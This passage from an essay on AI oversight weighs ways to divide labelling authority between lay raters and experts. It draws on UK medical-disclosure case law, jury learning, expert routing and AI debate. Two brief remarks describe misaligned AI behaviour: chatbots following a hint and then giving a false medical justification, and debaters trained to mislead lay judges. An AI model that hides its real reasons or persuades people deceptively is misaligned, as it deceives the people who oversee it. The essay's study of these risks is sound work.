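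Pan and colleagues' result limits what a platform can gain by changing who makes its decisions. Martel and colleagues asked all respondents to imagine disagreeing with a panel's decision, so their survey compares panels in the hardest case but can't show how much agreement would have mattered. The survey also included no actual posts, and people might accept a lay jury in general but object when it rules on a post about a vaccine or a politician they support. The earlier experiment used juries of ordinary users, so it does not contradict the finding that larger and better-qualified juries can match experts.

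Neither study measured whether the panels' decisions were correct, and some changes may affect acceptance and accuracy differently. Lay juries became more acceptable when they grew from 3 members to 30, but growing to 3,000 didn't raise acceptance further, even though it can improve accuracy. Under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 members, 86% with 30 (if a coin flip settles ties) and almost always with 3,000. Discussion also raised acceptance, although Martel and colleagues note that the evidence on whether it improves a group's judgment is mixed. Members who discuss a case can correct each other's mistakes or adopt them.

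## Ways to divide authority between the two groups

A developer who uses both lay overseers and domain experts has to decide which questions each group will answer and whose view prevails when they disagree. Giving more weight to accurate raters works only where someone can check the answers. The approaches below instead divide the questions, the votes, the cases or the information between the two groups.

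### Experts judge reliability and the public judges permission

One approach is to have domain experts judge how well a disputed feature predicts the right answer, and members of the public judge whether a model may use it if it predicts well. The model uses the feature only if both judgements are favourable. English and Scottish courts have divided authority along similar lines in cases about what doctors must tell their patients.

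Under the Bolam test, from the 1957 English case Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee, a doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Scottish courts apply an equivalent test. A judge can reject the professional opinion only in the rare case where it does not withstand logical analysis. The House of Lords later extended this approach to advice, so a doctor could usually keep quiet about a risk if enough colleagues would have done the same. *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (Tan, 2024) describes how the Supreme Court abandoned the rule on advice in 2015.

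It did so in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A pregnant woman with diabetes had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section and that this was not in their interests. The baby was injured during the birth.

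The court held that the medical profession sets the standard for identifying a treatment's risks, which takes medical skill, but not for deciding which risks to discuss, which doesn't take medical skill and depends on the patient's right to choose which risks to run. A doctor must therefore disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would. The court added that if the profession also set the standard for disclosure, judges would end up approving differences in practice that came from doctors' "divergent attitudes" to their patients rather than from medical science. Similarly, agreement among physicians about which features a model may use is weak evidence that the use is permissible, because it may reflect only a shared attitude.

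The UK Supreme Court drew the boundary more exactly in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A 39-year-old man died of a cardiac arrest after his cardiologist decided against prescribing an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. He had told her he was not in pain, and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. His family argued that she should at least have mentioned the drug. The court unanimously rejected the claim because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her view that the drug was not a reasonable option for him.

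The judges imagined a condition with ten possible treatments. If the doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports that view, the doctor must explain all four and their material risks but need not mention the other six. A developer who followed this rule would let experts list the features reliable enough to consider, and let the public decide which of those the model may use.

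The family's lawyer objected that patients cannot choose an option they never hear about. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024) reports the court's answer that describing every possible treatment would overwhelm patients and require doctors to present treatments they considered unsuitable. This answer is good for a medical consultation but weaker for a developer, who can publish the rejected features and the experts' reasons without burdening any patient.

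The objection that choosing what to measure already involves values is harder to answer. In the Montgomery case, the lower courts focused on the very small risk of a grave injury to the baby, while the Supreme Court focused on the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, because it can be traumatic and dangerous for the mother even if the baby is unharmed. Both figures came from the medical evidence. Which one mattered depended on how much weight to give the mother's experience, and no obstetrician could settle that by measuring more carefully. Similarly, a kidney specialist who reports only a formula's average accuracy treats an error near the transplant threshold as no worse than any other.

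Experts who are asked only about reliability could therefore decide much of which reasons are permitted without noticing. Developers could reduce this problem by asking patients which outcomes matter to them before the experts measure anything. The patients would still need experts to tell them which outcomes are possible.

The legal precedent is also limited to individual choice, since the court let each patient decide about her own body and did not give the public a vote. A developer can likewise let users decide when a feature affects only them, for instance by asking whether a medical model may consider their race. Individual choice is not possible for bail decisions or organ allocation, where one rule has to cover everyone, so a developer would need a way to combine many people's views on which features to permit. The discursive dilemma shows that splitting a question can itself change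 the result.

### Predicting each rater's verdict

Another approach is to record who gave each label, predict how each of those people would judge a new case, and state openly whose predicted verdicts count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built for toxic comments online.

Developers lose a lot of information when they discard raters' identities. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) found that in one dataset about a third of the raters had very low agreement with the majority labels (kappa below 0.3), and urged developers to release each person's labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two domain experts. On 2,885 of these, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but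 the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those 2,885 cases.

The overall results did not show this disagreement. Six AI models ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowd's, because the differences mostly cancelled out. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it could still learn different things from the two groups. A developer who compared only the rankings would have overlooked this possibility when choosing whom to hire.

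Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. They trained a model to predict a person's rating from the comment's text, the person's identity and the groups the person belonged to. The operator fills the 12 seats of a jury by describing who should sit in each, such as a Black woman or a political conservative. The system picks people from the dataset who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 sets of people and reports the median.

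On comments not used in training, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that predicts one rating for everybody. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a reason not to treat "physicians" or "the public" as if each had a single opinion. The ordinary model was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

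The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the proportion of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary model's on an average of 13.6% of comments, which tended to be ones that had divided the original raters. This shows that the choice of jury affects the verdict, but not that the new verdicts were better. Because the juries were defined by race, gender and politics, the experiment also does not show how well the method would predict the views of doctors or lawyers.

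Under this system, the operator can change the result by adjusting how many seats each group gets. In the example used earlier, lay overseers preferred a medical answer 70% of the time and experts preferred it 10% of the time. A jury of nine lay overseers and three experts would give that answer average support of 55%, but moving two seats to the experts would reduce it to 45%, reversing the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a company could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try out alternatives. Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which would help outsiders see how much depended on the operator's choice.

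Publishing the list of jurors may not be enough, because the voting rule can also affect the result. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) gave each simulated juror a personal reward model, had the jurors rank several answers and combined the rankings under four voting rules. Freedman chose the jurors' values to represent people of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The four rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jury mixed all three centuries. A jury of lay overseers and experts might be similarly divided. Freedman preferred instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular answer, because adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the result. Such copies are a problem for ordinary preference data.

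Predicted jurors have another weakness, which is that they do not learn. A model of a kidney specialist's labels from 2019 would not reflect the profession's later change of mind about race. Freedman proposes recruiting new raters at regular intervals and dropping the oldest. If the jury contains people from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the population's values shift by at most δ from one round to the next, the age of the jury adds an error of at most:

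(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With five rounds, the error is at most twice the shift between rounds. Using fewer rounds keeps the jury more up to date but makes it smaller, so it is less likely to represent the population well. The formula assumes gradual change, so it is of little use when a professional body reverses its position in a single announcement.

### Sending contested cases to experts

Experts' time is scarce, so a developer may prefer to have them judge only the difficult cases. Waseem suggested having experts judge only the tweets that crowd workers disagree about. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used disagreement between AI models to find the difficult cases.

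They worked on a project in which two education specialists were classifying what tutors say to pupils, with 30 possible labels. Six language models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks by following the specialists' first set of written instructions. For each remark, the researchers measured the models' disagreement as:

D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(6)

p is the share of the six models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels that any model chose. D is 0 if the models all agree, about 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all choose different labels.

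The specialists labelled 120 of the contested remarks and wrote a reason for each label. This took each specialist a little under three hours. A language model then used their labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, the six models' combined labels matched the specialists' on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, compared with 53.4% with the first instructions and 57.8% with a version the specialists had revised themselves over six months.

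Accuracy depended heavily on how the experts contributed. It was 53.7% at best when they edited revisions a language model had drafted, hardly better than with no revision. It reached 60.5% when they answered general questions about how to apply the labels. Developers who ask experts only to approve a model's proposals may therefore waste much of what the experts know.

The comparison does not show that three hours can replace six months. When the specialists explained the contested cases, they had already finished the longer process, which each estimated took them about 300 hours, so they knew which distinctions mattered. They had also produced the labels that the researchers used to measure accuracy. He and colleagues accept that people who skip the slow process may learn less about their data, and they tested the method on only one project.

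The main danger of this approach is that if all six models make the same mistake, D is 0 and no expert sees the case. In the tutoring study, the labels with the least disagreement covered more than half of the test remarks, but the models' F1 scores on them were only about 0.66 to 0.73, depending on the instructions. Low disagreement is therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy, although these figures do not measure how often all six models were wrong together, because the models disagreed on some of the remarks.

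In Jha's data, the two crowd workers agreed with each other on about 265 comparisons where both experts chose the opposite answer. A system that consulted experts only when crowd workers disagreed would have missed all of them. Replacing the crowd workers with AI models might not help, because all three models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

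Developers can try to choose models that make different mistakes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a method with this aim, which combines the answers of nine language models. But earlier evidence showed that models from different companies often fail on the same hard items. A simpler safeguard is to send experts a random sample of uncontested cases as well. If 2% of those cases contain a shared error, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The expert still has to recognise the error, and experts can share errors too. In Jha's data, the two experts who judged the same comparison gave different verdicts half the time, so a contested case should probably go to more than one expert.

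### Training on stated reasons

Developers can also collect people's reasons along with their choices and train models on both. This would distinguish objections that look identical in ordinary preference data.

Some developers have experts write down their reasons before any answers are compared. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, people with legal knowledge first wrote a rubric for each question, listing what a sound answer must contain. A program or an AI model scored the answers against the rubric, and the researchers paired answers with clearly different scores. A person then checked each pair, including the reasoning in both answers, against the same rubric. This makes it harder for a rater to prefer an answer just because it is longer or sounds more confident.

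However, the researchers kept only the pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic score. This makes the data more consistent but removes the cases in which a lawyer saw something the rubric had missed. A developer studying disagreement would need to keep those cases and ask the lawyer to explain them. A rubric written only by lawyers may also leave out things that matter to clients, such as whether they can understand the advice.

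An alternative is to let each rater explain their choices in their own words and train a model to reproduce that person's reasoning. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, did this with two language tasks, each with four raters. They trained a model to prefer the target rater's explanation of an item to another rater's, usually one with the same label. They treated the other rater's explanation as less typical of the target rater, not as wrong. The resulting models imitated individual raters more recognisably than models trained only on the target rater's own examples. A developer could use the same method to learn a physician's reasons and a patient's reasons without declaring either mistaken.

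But an explanation also contains a lot besides reasons. In one of the tasks, a program given a single explanation correctly identified which of the four people had written it about 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it averaged 50 explanations by the same person, it was right about 96% of the time. A simpler program that looked only at habits such as length and the use of words like "might" was right 50% of the time on single explanations. A model trained on experts' explanations may therefore learn their writing style more readily than their reasoning.

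The most serious difficulty is that people's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined their choices. Lin and colleagues found that giving a model the criteria experts say they use can make it worse at predicting the experts' scores. The tutoring study is more encouraging because labels with written reasons produced the best results, but it didn't test labels alone, so the reasons may have added little. Even if people's reasons are accurate, a model that learns to state them may still base its answers on something else, as the chatbots did when they followed a hint and then gave a medical justification. A developer would have to test whether changing the stated reason changes the answer.

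### Expert arguments and AI debate for lay judges

The last approach leaves the decision with lay overseers but gives them help. Experts could write arguments for them to read, but this is expensive, so researchers have tried using AI models as advocates. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less about the subject picks one. Each model has an incentive to point out mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

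*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods on disputed factual claims. After a debate, the judges were right this often:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| AI models imitating people, debaters unaware of whom | 77.3% |
| AI models imitating people, debaters aware of whom | 78.5% |

Judges were up to 19 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Lay overseers who would otherwise hear only one adviser may therefore be better off also hearing an opponent, however expert the adviser seems.

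Other results are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit, but cites earlier work by Parrish and colleagues in which a single round of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference between human and AI judges described in its title. This need not conflict with the high scores in the table, because a judge can be right after a debate without changing its mind. But it does mean that developers should be careful about replacing lay people with AI models that imitate them. Such a model may be more accurate, but it cannot consent on the public's behalf.

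Even with debate, the human judges were wrong about three times in ten. Adding judges might not help much, because people who watch the same debate will tend to be misled together if both debaters leave out an important fact.

Critics can also object that debate rewards persuasion. A debater who argues well for a false answer may beat one who argues badly for a true one, and training a model to win over lay judges could make it better at misleading them. Experiments can check for this when the correct answer is known. Whether a hospital may use a patient's race has no known correct answer, so a developer can't use the judges' accuracy to tell whether they were informed or manipulated. The developer could at least check whether the judges understood the facts after the debate and whether they kept their view after hearing the best reply to it.

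### One case under all five approaches

The facts of the Montgomery case show how much the choice of approach can matter. Suppose a hospital is training a model to advise pregnant patients with diabetes. Answer A explains the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia and offers a caesarean. Answer B recommends a vaginal birth and leaves out the risk, because most patients who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The disputed feature is the patient's likely reaction. In this invented example, lay overseers prefer A 80% of the time and obstetricians prefer it 30% of the time.

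| Approach | Who has the final say | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by kind of question | Patients, on what to disclose | A |
| Predict a jury's verdict | Whoever chooses the jury | A if at least 5 of the 12 seats are lay, otherwise B |
| Send contested cases to experts | Obstetricians, if the models disagree | Usually B |
| Train on stated reasons | Whoever decides which reasons count | A or B |
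| Give lay judges expert arguments | Lay overseers | Probably A |

If the hospital divides the questions, obstetricians say how large the risks are and confirm that a caesarean is a reasonable option. Whether to mention the risk then depends on whether a patient would consider it significant, which leads to A. This matches the court's decision because the approach copies the court's rule. The approach could still fail if the obstetricians reported only the risk of severe injury to the baby, since patients might then see little reason to want the information.

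Sending contested cases to experts works badly here whether or not the system finds the case. If the AI models were all trained on records of doctors who kept quiet about the risk, they may all answer B, and nobody will review the case. If their answers differ, the case goes to obstetricians, who choose B 70% of the time. Obstetricians know the most about shoulder dystocia, but the dispute is about what a patient is entitled to hear.

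If the hospital collected each group's reasons, the obstetricians might write that the patient would choose an unnecessary operation, and the lay overseers that she has a right to know. The hospital could then see that the two groups agree about the 9–10% figure but disagree about whether a patient's likely choice is a legitimate reason to withhold it. It would still need a rule for deciding between them. A rubric written by these obstetricians would probably reward B, and one written by patients would reward A.

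A debate might change some lay overseers' minds in either direction. The model arguing for B could point out that the risk of a nerve injury to the baby's arm is only about 1 in 500 and surgery also has risks. The model arguing for A could reply that the emergency is dangerous for the mother, while a planned caesarean carries an extremely small risk for her. Lay overseers who hear both arguments would understand the choice better than those who only compare the two answers, and most would probably still want the patient to know.

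The results would differ if the two groups disagreed about the size of the risk. Suppose lay overseers thought a patient's risk was negligible because she felt well, while obstetricians put it at 10% because of her diabetes. Dividing the questions would give this one to the obstetricians. Sending it to experts would do the same, provided the models disagreed. A jury with a lay majority could get it wrong, and a debate would help only if the lay judges recognised the better evidence.
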